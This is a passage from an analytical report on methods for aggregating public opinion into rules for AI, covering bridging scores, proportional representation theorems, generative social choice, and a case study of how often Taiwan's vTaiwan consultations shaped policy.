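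|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q | 80% | 65% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| R | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Each measure ranks a different statement first. In this simple setting, the note intercept is the average of the two agreement rates minus 0.2, so each extra point of agreement in one group offsets a point lost in the other. P ranks first on this measure and would meet the publication rule, even though half of group B does not agree with it. Group-aware consensus multiplies the rates, which allows less compensation between groups, and it ranks Q first. Max-min agreement allows no compensation. By choosing a measure, an organiser selecting rules for an AI therefore also decides how far strong support in one group can make up for weak support in the other.

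The measures also differ in how many divides they can take into account. Community Notes assumes that one scale captures the disagreement that matters. Suppose 80% of the raters in each political camp are under 50 and approve of a note, while the rest are 50 or older and reject it. Because support is equal in both camps, the note gets an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of 0, and it qualifies even though an entire age group rejected it. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second factor, but it reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew. The small gain shows that one scale was adequate for early ratings by Americans on Twitter, but this is weak evidence about votes on AI, where opinion may not follow party lines.

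Polis sorts participants into up to five groups on a two-dimensional map, so it might place the older raters in a group of their own if age shaped their votes on enough statements. Max-min agreement would expose the split with a score of zero, provided the organiser had asked about age. It can cover any number of divides, even overlapping ones, but adding a group can lower the score and never raise it. Small groups also produce low scores by chance. If 80% of a population supports a statement and an organiser divides 200 randomly chosen participants into 20 groups of ten, there is about a 92% chance that support will be 60% or lower in at least one group.

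### Bridging scores as a training signal

Developers can also use a bridging score to train a language model. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from community feedback. It adapts the usual technique for training chatbots, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Here, the second model predicts how different types of users would rate a note. The software then uses those predictions to estimate the note's intercept, which becomes the reward.

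The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment. It predicts that a model trained only to maximise the predicted intercept would settle on a safe, bland style, and suggests also rewarding novelty. It also warns of notes that persuade all sides but are wrong. If the reward came from a single-factor model, the trained system would also have no incentive to satisfy both sides of any divide that the factor doesn't capture.

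X has since put a related system into use. Miller and colleagues describe an AI writer that uses a version of Grok, the company's language model, further trained on Community Notes data. A smaller model, trained partly on whether earlier notes qualified, picks the best of up to three drafts. Other filters reject weak drafts, and the system withdraws notes that get poor ratings. Human contributors still decide what X displays. In June 2026 this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that qualified, while using 22% of the ratings. It has clearly become good at writing notes that qualify, but these figures do not measure whether its notes are more accurate.

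Li and Bakker examined who approves of machine-written notes. Their AI writer, which combines web searches, a language model and quality checks, published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Every political group rated the AI notes higher on average. After adjusting for differences between individual notes and raters, the advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

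## Social choice theory: agreement across groups or proportional representation

The rankings described so far score each statement separately and select those with the highest scores. The selected statements can all appeal to the same people, leaving others with none they support. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, offers ways to judge the selection as a whole. Its theorems hold for every pattern of votes that fits their assumptions, so they can rule out failures that tests on a few datasets might miss.

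### Statements as candidates

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that choosing statements from people's votes is the same problem as electing a committee. In an approval-based committee election, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and a rule fills a fixed number of seats based on those approvals. Here the statements are the candidates, an agree vote is an approval, and the final list is the committee. Disagree votes and passes both count as non-approval, so it is hard to tell opposition from indifference, as it is in Polis.

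With $n$ voters and $k$ places on the list, dividing the places equally would give one to every $n/k$ voters. A list satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least $n/k$ voters who all approve the same statement, at least one voter approves something on the list. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proved in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that such a list always exists, although several well-known voting rules can fail to find one.

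### A consensus list that leaves out 30 people

Suppose the software has divided 100 people into two opinion groups of 50, and an organiser wants five rules for a chatbot. In each group, 35 people support the same five general statements, such as "The AI should be honest". The other 15 pass on all five because they find them too vague to matter. The 30 people who passed all want one rule that nobody else accepts: "The AI should never act as a friend or companion."

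| Measure | Each general statement | The shared demand |
|---|---|---|
| Total agreement | 70 | 30 |
| Max-min agreement | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Note intercept (simplified model) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Every measure ranks the general statements highest, so all five go on the list and 30 people get no statement they support. With 100 people and five places, any 20 people who agree on a statement are entitled to a place, so the list fails the test. Replacing any one of the general statements with the demand would fix this, and the other 70 people would still have four statements they support.

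The 30 would not benefit if Polis recognised them as a separate opinion group. With three groups of 35, 35 and 30, the group-aware consensus of each general statement drops to 0.03, because nobody in the third group agrees with it. But the score for the 30's demand drops to 0.0007, because nobody in the other two groups agrees with it, so the general statements still rank first.

Justified representation is a weak requirement, however. If 11 of the 30 people also agreed with one of the general statements, the original list would satisfy it, because any 20 of the 30 would include at least one of those 11. The other 19 would still agree with nothing on the list.

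Aziz and colleagues therefore also defined extended justified representation, which entitles larger groups to more. For every whole number $\ell$ up to $k$, a group of at least $\ell n/k$ people who agree on at least $\ell$ statements must include someone who approves at least $\ell$ statements on the list. The 70 supporters of the general statements exceed the 60 needed for $\ell = 3$, so at least one of them must approve at least three of the five listed statements. Proportional justified representation, which lies between the original and extended versions, requires the list to include at least $\ell$ statements that someone in the group approves, but no single member has to approve them all. A list that passes the extended test also passes the other two, as *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) notes.

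Proportional Approval Voting is one rule that always passes the extended test. Each person adds 1 point to a list's score for the first statement on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The list with the most points wins. The five general statements earn 70 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 160 points. Four general statements and the demand earn about 176 points, with about 146 from the 70 and 30 from the minority. The fifth general statement adds only 14 points because its supporters already have four others.

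### How much agreement proportionality costs

In the example, the repaired list has a lower bridging score, with max-min agreement totalling 3.1 over the five statements, compared with 3.5 for the original. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) call the ratio of the original score to the repaired one, here about 1.13, the price of justified representation. They proved that for max-min agreement this ratio can be as high as $k$, the number of places. In the worst case, an organiser choosing ten statements could keep only a tenth of the score.

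That worst case requires unusually scattered opinions. Suppose the participants fall into $\gamma$ groups, where $\gamma$ is smaller than $k$, and each group has at least one statement that all its members approve. The price is then at most $k/(k-\gamma)$, because the organiser can pass the test with one statement for each group and fill the remaining places by score alone. The 70 and the 30 are two such groups, so with five places the price could not exceed 1.67.

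Revel and colleagues then tried the constraint on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis. They chose eight comments for each of ten questions, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants as the groups. When they ranked comments by max-min agreement alone, the list failed justified representation on half of the questions, and on average 15% of participants approved of none of the comments on it. With the constraint, that share fell to 4%, while the total score fell by only about 6%. Every political group gained, even though the method does not use the political labels to enforce representation. Software had predicted most of the votes, so the percentages are partly estimates.

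Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared more rules on the same Remesh data and then on votes from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. On the more controversial questions, bridging left fewer people unrepresented than a simple count of approvals did, but it usually did worse than rules based on justified representation. Those rules, however, chose statements with less support across political groups than bridging did. No rule was best on every criterion. For lists of moderate length, a rule designed only to cover the range of opinions sometimes represented more people than the proportional rules.

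### Guarantees from incomplete votes

The tests above require knowing what every participant thinks of every statement, which a Polis organiser never does. Halpern and colleagues report that people submitted 197 statements in the Uber conversation and that the average participant voted on fewer than 11. They asked how many participants, each voting on only a few statements, an algorithm needs before it can guarantee a representative list.

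The simplest design fixes in advance which statements each person will see. This prevents early voters from influencing what later ones vote on, but it can require an impossible number of people. Suppose the organiser must choose a representative list of two statements from three, where half of the participants approve only statement 1 and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. The list must include statement 1, but the organiser can't tell this from the totals because all three statements have exactly 50% approval. Only votes from people who saw at least two of the three can reveal that statements 2 and 3 have the same supporters. Among $m$ statements there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter, so the number of voters has to grow with the square of $m$.

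For longer lists, the decisive information can be in larger combinations of statements. Halpern and colleagues constructed cases in which the number of voters must grow at least as fast as $m^{11}$, where $m$ is the number of statements, so doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of voters needed by about 2,000.

Their own algorithm adapts to the votes as they arrive. It starts with an arbitrary list of $k$ statements and shows each new participant the whole list plus a few other statements. It uses the votes to estimate how many points each outside statement would add under Proportional Approval Voting. It then adds the statement that would gain the most points, drops the one whose removal would lose the fewest, and repeats the process with new participants. It can stop once no outside statement would add $1/k$ of a point or more per person, because any list that meets this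 condition satisfies extended justified representation. The five general statements in the example do not meet it, because the demand would add 0.3 points per person, which is above the limit of 0.2.

With this method, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. Even so, for five places, 100 statements, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula from Halpern and colleagues puts the number needed for the guarantee at roughly two billion. This is a worst-case upper bound, and real votes should be much easier to handle, but no consultation of ordinary size could rely on the guarantee.

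Their tests at ordinary sizes used 13 Polis datasets, each with 87 to 1,000 voters. The team filled in missing votes by matrix factorisation so that they could simulate an algorithm that chooses which statements participants vote on. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements. An improved version of the algorithm, which reuses earlier votes and shows promising statements more often, met the stopping condition in 83% of runs. Picking the statements with the most approvals met it in only 62%, even with access to every vote. A list can be representative without meeting the condition, so these figures may understate how often each method produces a representative list.

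The results are less informative about Polis's own selections. Halpern and colleagues compared their algorithm with total approvals and did not test group-aware consensus. They also removed every statement that more than 60% of participants approved, because near-universal statements make the test trivial to pass. Many Polis organisers hope to find these widely approved statements. Where they exist, a consensus list may represent almost everyone without any special rule.

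Votes from Reddit, a discussion site, show how much a list chosen by total approvals can differ from a proportional one when opinion is sharply divided. The team combined voters from a general politics forum and a conservative one and chose ten comments out of 2,135. The ten with the most approvals left about a quarter of voters with at most one comment they liked. A proportional rule using the same information left fewer than 10% of voters in that position.

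To use the algorithm in Polis, an organiser would have to give it at least partial control of routing. The guarantee would not cover statements submitted too late for enough people to vote on them, so the organiser would also need a deadline for submissions.

### Writing a proportional slate

Sometimes none of the submitted statements expresses what a group has in common. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model write the statements. The model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and writes a statement that as many people as possible in a given set would rate highly.

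To choose five statements for 100 people, the process first looks for a statement and a group of 20 people such that the lowest rating anyone in the group gives the statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the process with those who remain until it has five statements. If the model does both jobs perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation, a test that Fish and colleagues devised. For $n$ people and $k$ statements, the test requires that everyone can be assigned to one statement on the slate, with equal numbers for each, so that no group of $n/k$ people has a legitimate complaint. A group has one if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statement below it.

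The equal numbers prevent a distortion that ordinary justified representation allows. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side leaves nobody out, but a reader would think opinion was evenly split. Under the balanced test, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the space.

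Fish and colleagues deliberately treat each statement as a complete viewpoint. They argue that if people could add up their partial agreement with several statements, the process would tend to produce vague, inoffensive statements.

In August 2024 the team tried the process on abortion policy. A hundred US residents described their views, and OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted ratings and wrote the statements. When two people's actual ratings differed, the model's predictions put them in the right order about 87% of the time. Of the five statements in the slate, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The team then matched a fresh sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each, in the way that gave the highest ratings, and 84 of them rated their statement's match to their views as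 excellent or exceptional. A slate that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single request scored nearly as well, with 78. The process therefore added little to the ratings in this trial, but it does provide a guarantee, which holds only to the extent that the model predicts ratings and writes statements well.

Boehmer and colleagues worked out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. For example, if the model finds statements with only 80% of the support of the best possible statement, the process protects only groups at least 25% larger than their fair size. Errors in the predicted ratings mean that a group must also prefer the missing statement by a wider margin for the guarantee to apply. The follow-up also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words, so the process can produce a few long statements or many short ones.

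One test used comments by 41 people from a Polis consultation on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slate, limited to 164 words, scored an average of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for the best of four simpler methods. GPT-4o assigned these scores, though with different instructions from those used to build the slate, and the residents did not rate the slate themselves. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a final vote by real participants on the slate and on one another's statements. An organiser would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds for complaint.

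### A veto for minorities

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, is an AI system that turns the written opinions of a group into a single statement of common ground. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system chooses that statement. A specially trained language model drafts 16 statements, other software predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and a voting method called the Schulze rule picks a winner. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The members themselves then rank the four, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement.

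The Schulze rule compares statements in pairs. A statement that a majority prefers to each of the others always wins, however much the minority dislikes it. Chooi and colleagues consider this property wrong for finding common ground. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the final statements on average across their experiments, but an average effect does not guarantee protection for the minority in any particular group.

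Chooi and colleagues recommend a test that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and the larger the coalition, the smaller that share has to be. For example, a coalition with 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all rank more than 70% of the alternatives above it. In general, a coalition $T$ of the $n$ participants blocks a statement if its members all prefer every statement in some set $S$ to it, and

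$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the share of all possible statements that belong to $S$. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. The small allowance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because a language model can write endlessly many statements, and without it there may be none that every coalition has to accept. The smallest $\varepsilon$ at which a statement escapes every block measures its quality as common ground, with zero the best score.

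If 30% of the participants rank all the statements in the same order, they can in effect veto the 30% of statements they rank lowest. This protects them less than justified representation would, since they cannot insist on a statement of their own. But it applies when only one statement is chosen and groups cannot each have their own.

An example from the paper shows how the proportional veto core differs from the Schulze rule. Suppose a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects the insult. Under the proportional veto core, any group of more than 1% of the voters can block it if its members prefer the other 99 statements.

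This protection depends on the pool of drafts. If half of the statements were insulting, a 30% minority could veto only the worst of them. Whoever chooses the language model and its instructions therefore also determines how well each coalition's veto protects it. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

To find a statement in the core, their procedure draws a sample of statements, asks a randomly chosen participant to delete the one they like least, and repeats this with other participants until one statement is left. The number of statements and deletions needed grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. They also found that a sample of roughly $1/\varepsilon$ statements will very probably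 contain one in the core, but identifying one takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Even for a modest target, such as an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 10,800 statements. Nobody could pick their least favourite out of so many, and replacing each deletion with a series of pairwise choices would take about 58 million comparisons. As with the algorithm of Halpern and colleagues, practical use would have to rely on small samples and evidence that they work well enough.

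The evidence so far comes from simulated voters. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with varied backgrounds, writing a statement as each person and then ranking all 100 statements as that person would. They gave each voting method a sample of only 20 voters and 20 statements. The table gives the average $\varepsilon$ of the winning statement for two of the topics. "Veto" always picks from the core of the sample, and plurality picks the statement that the most voters rank first.

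| Method | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

The Schulze rule's average is at least ten times that of the veto method on both topics, but it is still small. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.0108 means a coalition's veto would fail if it were about one percentage point weaker. The criticism of the Habermas Machine is sound with regard to guarantees, but the simulation gives little reason to think that the machine's voting rule often picks divisive statements. The simulation also did not test the whole system.

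The results were more worrying for language models that write the common-ground statement themselves. They did well for a mixed population. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives, the statement a model wrote about abortion after reading 20 of their opinions had an average $\varepsilon$ of 0.23, worse than a statement picked at random (0.18). The veto method stayed at 0.001. A compromise written by a model may suit the general public but miss what a particular group has in common.

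### Which goal suits a list of AI principles

One argument for requiring agreement across groups is that a proportional list can give a model contradictory instructions, as in the earlier example of the cautious and frank camps. The abortion slate represents American opinion well, but it would also contradict itself as a set of instructions. The ban on AI companions contradicts nothing else on its list, but putting it in the constitution would bind the 70 people who did not accept it. Every general statement, by contrast, had the support of 70% of both groups.

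However, if the constitution omits the question of whether the chatbot should act as a companion, the developer decides. Someone who read only the five general statements would also not learn that three in ten participants, spread evenly over both groups, wanted a ban. They would have learned this from a proportional slate. The developer could then respond without imposing a ban on everyone, perhaps by letting users switch the behaviour off.

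A proportional slate is therefore better suited to informing the people who write the rules than to serving as the rules. Boehmer and colleagues intend theirs only to inform decisions. Agreement across groups is a more natural condition for the final text, provided the writers have already seen what this condition excludes. An organiser who needs a single wording for a disputed principle could use the proportional veto core, which would at least exclude the wordings that a sizeable minority finds worst.

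### Choices outside the theorems

The organiser decides how many statements to select, and that number alone can determine whether a minority has a claim. The 30 people in the example have a claim if the list has five places, because a group then needs only 20 people, but not if it has three, because it then needs 34.

The result also depends on how statements are worded. If 15 of them had approved "The AI should never act as a friend" and the other 15 only "The AI should not offer companionship", neither group would reach 20, although all 30 want much the same thing. The theorems take the statements and votes as given, so they don't account for two statements that express the same demand. They also don't cover statements removed in moderation. If the organiser had rejected the demand before the vote, the five general statements would pass every version of the test.

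The theorems also do not determine whose votes should count. Revel and colleagues raise this question for online comments, where the relevant population could be everyone on the platform or only those who saw the post. The choice is harder for a chatbot with users in many countries, and a group large enough to qualify for representation in one population may be far too small in another.

Finally, the tests take no account of what a group wants. Twenty people who want the chatbot to insult a religious minority would have the same claim to a place as twenty who want it to protect children. Most organisers would rightly refuse the first group, but they would need a reason other than the votes.

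## vTaiwan: how often consensus became policy

The longest record of a government responding to Polis results comes from vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process. The civic-technology community g0v built it after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied parliament for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. In December 2014, Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of internet regulation, asked participants at a g0v hackathon for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. According to Barry's *vTaiwan* (2016), she promised in return that the results would bind the government.

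Admirers often credit vTaiwan with 26 pieces of legislation, or with government action on 80% of its topics. Both numbers seem to come from the organisers' own tally of topics, and much of vTaiwan's early record does not involve Polis.

### From proposal to government reply

Tang and Green discussed the procedure in July 2017. Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped set up vTaiwan, was by then Taiwan's digital minister. Three parties ran the process: the g0v volunteers, the ministries, and the Information Industry Institute, which translated legal language into everyday speech. Any of the three could propose a topic, but the other two had to agree. Tang's slides from December 2015, *g0v* (唐鳳, 2015), list three more conditions: the people most affected had to be internet users, the topic had to bear directly on laws or regulations, and the proposer could not bring a ready-made solution.

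The organisers then approached people who had written about the topic or shown an interest in it, including legislators, and negotiated the wording of the question with them. In the Uber case, agreeing on the title alone took two months, because a side that found it unfair might have boycotted the discussion. The responsible ministry or the proposer also prepared slides on the issue, and the interested parties checked how the slides portrayed them.

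The online discussion lasted at least 30 days. A live-streamed meeting of officials, companies, experts and citizens followed. In the cases that used Polis, the organisers promised in advance that the meeting would discuss only the Polis results, which gave people a reason to vote and write statements. At the meeting, participants proposed ideas that addressed the shared concerns. The ministry turned these into a draft, and civil society groups could offer rival drafts. The ministry had at most seven days to answer each question from the public. Finally, a minister or the premier signed one version. A regulation could then take effect, but a law still needed a vote in parliament. Barry adds that the government had to give a point-by-point explanation for any consensus it did not adopt.

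The earliest cases ran on Discourse, a conventional forum with replies, where each ministry had its own account. Three volunteers moderated it full time, yet the number of people consulted averaged only in the tens. The first topic was a law on closely held companies, a legal form that start-ups wanted. Discussion opened on 1 February 2015, a working group formed in March, and the draft reached parliament on 1 May. Tang told Green that the law passed quickly because the start-ups' demand was clear and aides from every party had watched or joined the drafting.

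g0v turned to Polis after one of its founders, Chia-Liang Kao, had used it to settle a dispute among organisers of open-source conferences. Barry counts Uber as vTaiwan's twelfth topic. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a case summary, calls Uber the first test of the process, but at least one law had already gone through it without Polis.

### Uber, 2015 to 2019

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013. It described itself as a technology platform, which taxi firms and the authorities regarded as a misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2017). The consultation concerned UberX, whose drivers carried passengers in their own cars. Tang recalls that the organisers avoided a general debate about the sharing economy and asked only whether people without a professional licence could carry passengers for money. In the introduction to the Polis conversation, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers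 in private cars"), participants were asked whether UberX should obey the same laws as taxis and rental-car firms. According to the introduction, the aim was to find the range of opinion groups and the views they shared, not to count how many people held each view. The organisers would ask the transport ministry to respond, but this did not make the result binding.

Accounts differ on how many people took part. *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng's study of how users, moderators and software shaped the discussion, reports 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung reports 4,500. Dividing the 47,539 votes by 4,500 people gives an average of 10.6 each, consistent with the figure of fewer than 11 that Halpern and colleagues reported.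 The 4,500 may therefore include people who opened the conversation but never voted.

The conversation ran for four weeks in the summer of 2015. According to extracts from Tang's account, translated by Nishio in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, four opinion groups appeared at first and merged into two within days. Polis recalculates the number of groups as votes arrive, so the merger may not mean that anyone changed their mind. One group had 45% of participants, and 75% of its members agreed that the city of Taipei should cancel Uber's company registration. The other had 54% of participants, and 77% of its members agreed with its typical statement, that they preferred Uber even when taxis were plentiful.

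A week later the shares were 43% and 56%. The first group had moved to the milder demand that the ministry act against unlicensed passenger vehicles (87%). The second praised UberX for breaking an unwritten rule that taxi drivers had to join a fleet to survive (93%). MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes the anti-Uber group as about twice as large as its rival. Tang's slides show it as the smaller group, and they are better evidence for those weeks because they date from the year of the consultation.

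Participants could see which statements did well in both groups, and some began to write for that audience. One statement that won 95% support across the groups urged the government to use the occasion to make taxi firms improve their management, so that passengers and drivers would enjoy the same quality as with Uber. By the fourth week Tang's slides list six suggestions:

- The government should set up a fair regulatory regime instead of protecting vested interests.
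- Uber should explain convincingly how it would deal with tax in Taiwan.
- UberX cars should display their registration and the driver's details, as taxis do.
- Transport needs stricter checks than general service platforms, as food and medicine do.
- Private passenger cars should be registered, carry extra passenger insurance and work at most two shifts a day.
- Drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms.

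The public meeting on 27 August 2015 drew 1,875 people, according to Shareable. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its insurance with the transport minister. A taxi drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms. Taiwan Taxi Fleet promised better service in exchange for prices that varied with demand. Tang later acknowledged that UberX "did not yet meet these promises".

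Shareable dates the government's agreement to ratify the consensus to 23 May 2016, just after a new administration took office, while Tang later gave the date as August. Barry lists four ratified points. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow. App-booked high-end taxis could operate if they did not undercut existing meters. Dispatch apps had to show the car's and driver's identity, the estimated fare and customer ratings. Operators had to report each ride to the finance ministry for tax. The last two points develop suggestions from Polis, but the changes on paint and minimum fares are not among the six suggestions made there. Polis also produced a suggestion to limit drivers to two shifts a day, which is not among the ratified points. Collins and Tang (2016) mention a further item, support for similar platforms run by co-operatives in poorly served areas, although participants had not agreed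 on how to fund it.

According to Tang, the resulting rules for "diversified taxis" let both Uber and local co-operatives operate and allowed higher fares at busy times. The rules did not legalise UberX as it was then operating. In July 2016 Tang told Collins that the new administration had also adopted three tactics outside the vTaiwan consensus: cancelling Uber's foreign investment permit, pursuing the company for tax fraud and continuing to fine UberX drivers. The fines were compatible with the new rules because Uber had not registered as a local company.

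The conflict then got worse. In August 2016 the government threatened to expel Uber (Toh, *Taiwan Says It May Order Uber to Exit the Market*, 2016). By November Uber was urging the president to let the people decide whether it could stay (Toh, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*, 2016). In December parliament raised the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, and Uber complained that it had done so without consultation (Fortune, 2016). Uber suspended its service on 10 February 2017, hoping to "reset" its talks with the government (FPRI, *Uber's Taiwan Trauma*, 2017), and returned that April.

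By 2019 Uber was working with rental-car companies, and it defended this model as fully legal in *Push a button and get the facts* (2019). In May of that year the transport ministry passed regulation 103-1, despite Uber's objections to the costs for drivers and small firms. Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had consulted little and ignored 7,000 public comments. It is debatable whether the regulation broke with the 2015 consensus. Participants had wanted UberX to follow taxi practices, but they had also wanted rules that did not protect vested interests, so each side could cite part of the consensus in its favor.

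Tang later concluded that Uber was operating legally in Taipei and that taxi companies had adopted its method of dispatching cars. Taxis booked by app therefore remained legal after the dispute. But consensus alone did not make Uber comply, since the company also faced very large fines.

### Where the 26 and the 80% come from

The 80% figure comes from vTaiwan itself. In August 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that vTaiwan's website listed 26 cases and said 80% had led to "decisive government action". Shu-Yang Lin, one of the organisers, gave the underlying numbers in a passage quoted in *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology*. She counted more than 26 topics, 20 of which had contributed to such action. Twenty out of 26 is 77%. vTaiwan's current site, *Where do we go as a society?*, last updated in December 2023, still gives 80%, now for more than 28 cases, and does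 not define decisive action.

Others have since made the claim stronger. In a draft of *Plurality*, a book Tang co-wrote, it became that 80% of 28 issues had led to "legislative action". vTaiwan volunteers discussed the draft in a chat archived by g0v (2024). GovLab, a research centre on governance, was regularly citing 26 pieces of legislation by January 2020, when its staff asked Tang whether the number had changed. Tang replied that it had not, although a few items had moved from draft to law (transcript in Gambrell, Tang and Noveck, 2020). The count had therefore included drafts. Tang's example of a current case, electric scooters, had produced an agreement but no regulation. Five years later, Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, still credited vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation.

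The list that Tang gave Green in 2017 is a better starting point. It had about six laws and six or seven regulations. The laws covered closely held companies, electronic taxation, Uber, financial technology, cybersecurity and a wider reform of company law. The regulations included rules on telework, telemedicine and online shopping. Parliament had not yet passed the bills on cybersecurity and financial technology, so at most ten or eleven of these measures were in force then.

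| Case | Online tool | Documented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Closely held companies, 2015 | Discourse | Law passed |
| Uber, 2015–16 | Polis | New rules for taxis booked by app |
| Online alcohol sales, 2016 | Polis | Draft bill withdrawn |
| Intimate images shared without consent, 2017 | Polis | Survey completed, no law reported |
| Cyberbullying | Unclear | Agreement that no new law was necessary |
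| Financial technology trials | Unclear | Law passed |
| Cybersecurity | Unclear | Bill before parliament in July 2017 |
| Electric scooters | Unclear | Agreement, but no regulation by January 2020 |

Several of these cases could count as successes or failures. The cyberbullying discussion reached a clear conclusion, but it called for no legislation. On alcohol, the finance ministry had spent about four years in fruitless talks with merchants, online platforms and groups worried about sales to children. About 450 people joined the vTaiwan discussion in March 2016. Within weeks they recommended that only a few platforms should sell alcohol, with payment by credit card and collection at convenience stores. The government put this into a draft bill by late April. The next administration withdrew every bill awaiting approval, and the alcohol bill never returned. The case is a success if a draft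 bill counts as decisive action, and Barry listed it as one in 2016, but the discussion did not make it possible to buy alcohol online.

The usual figure for participation, 200,000 people, has a similar history. MIT Technology Review and Yang and Bachmann count them as participants, New Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* calls them users, and Democracy Technologies says they were on vTaiwan's mailing list by 2020. Tang told Green that a typical case drew at most hundreds of people. Even 1,000 people in each of 28 cases would total only 28,000, so the 200,000 cannot be people who voted or commented.

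### How much of this was due to Polis

The 80% is not a success rate for Polis. Nine of the measures on Tang's 2017 list, including the company law, electronic taxation, telework and telemedicine, match topics that the 2015 slides present separately from the newer Polis discussions of Uber and Airbnb. Some of these topics may have gone through Polis later, but the company law shows that a working group, public meetings and a committed minister could produce legislation without Polis.

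Barry reports that participation grew a hundredfold after the switch to Polis. The software probably helped, since a vote takes less effort than a forum post and volunteers no longer had to moderate the opening discussion. But the topics had also changed. Tang told Green that few people feel entitled to speak about removing personal details from data, whereas everybody has an opinion on Uber. The organisers were also buying Facebook advertisements.

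The alcohol case is a more useful comparison because another method had already failed to resolve the same dispute. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock ended almost at once because the two sides had never dealt with each other's ideas before. His explanation is plausible, although he has an obvious interest in it. vTaiwan also brought in hundreds of new participants and different facilitators, so the quick agreement is evidence for the whole process and only indirectly for the voting software.

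The choice of topics also favoured agreement. All three parties had to consent to a topic, and Tang told Gambrell that vTaiwan worked better the less legislators and ministers knew about an issue. Uber was an exception, with entrenched interests on both sides. A high success rate on new technical questions is weak evidence of how a dispute over pensions would go, since the parties to it have had decades to settle into their positions.

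### Why use declined

The *Plurality* draft attributes vTaiwan's "relative decline" to the effort it required, its narrow scope, and the government's lack of any duty to respond. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" in MIT Technology Review because the government did not have to respond. The Computational Democracy Project writes that staff at the relevant agencies must take part, but officials who attend every meeting can still reject the result.

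Tsai's promise of a binding result depended on having a minister who would keep it. A digital communications bill that came out of vTaiwan would have turned the promise into law by requiring the cabinet to respond to citizen-led forums, but parliament did not pass it. Tang told GovLab that the obstacle was technical, because both main presidential candidates had promised a separate digital ministry, which made a clause addressed to the whole cabinet out of date. Tang expected the law creating the ministry to include the duty to respond instead. Four years later, the *Plurality* draft still listed the lack of such a duty as a cause of vTaiwan's decline.

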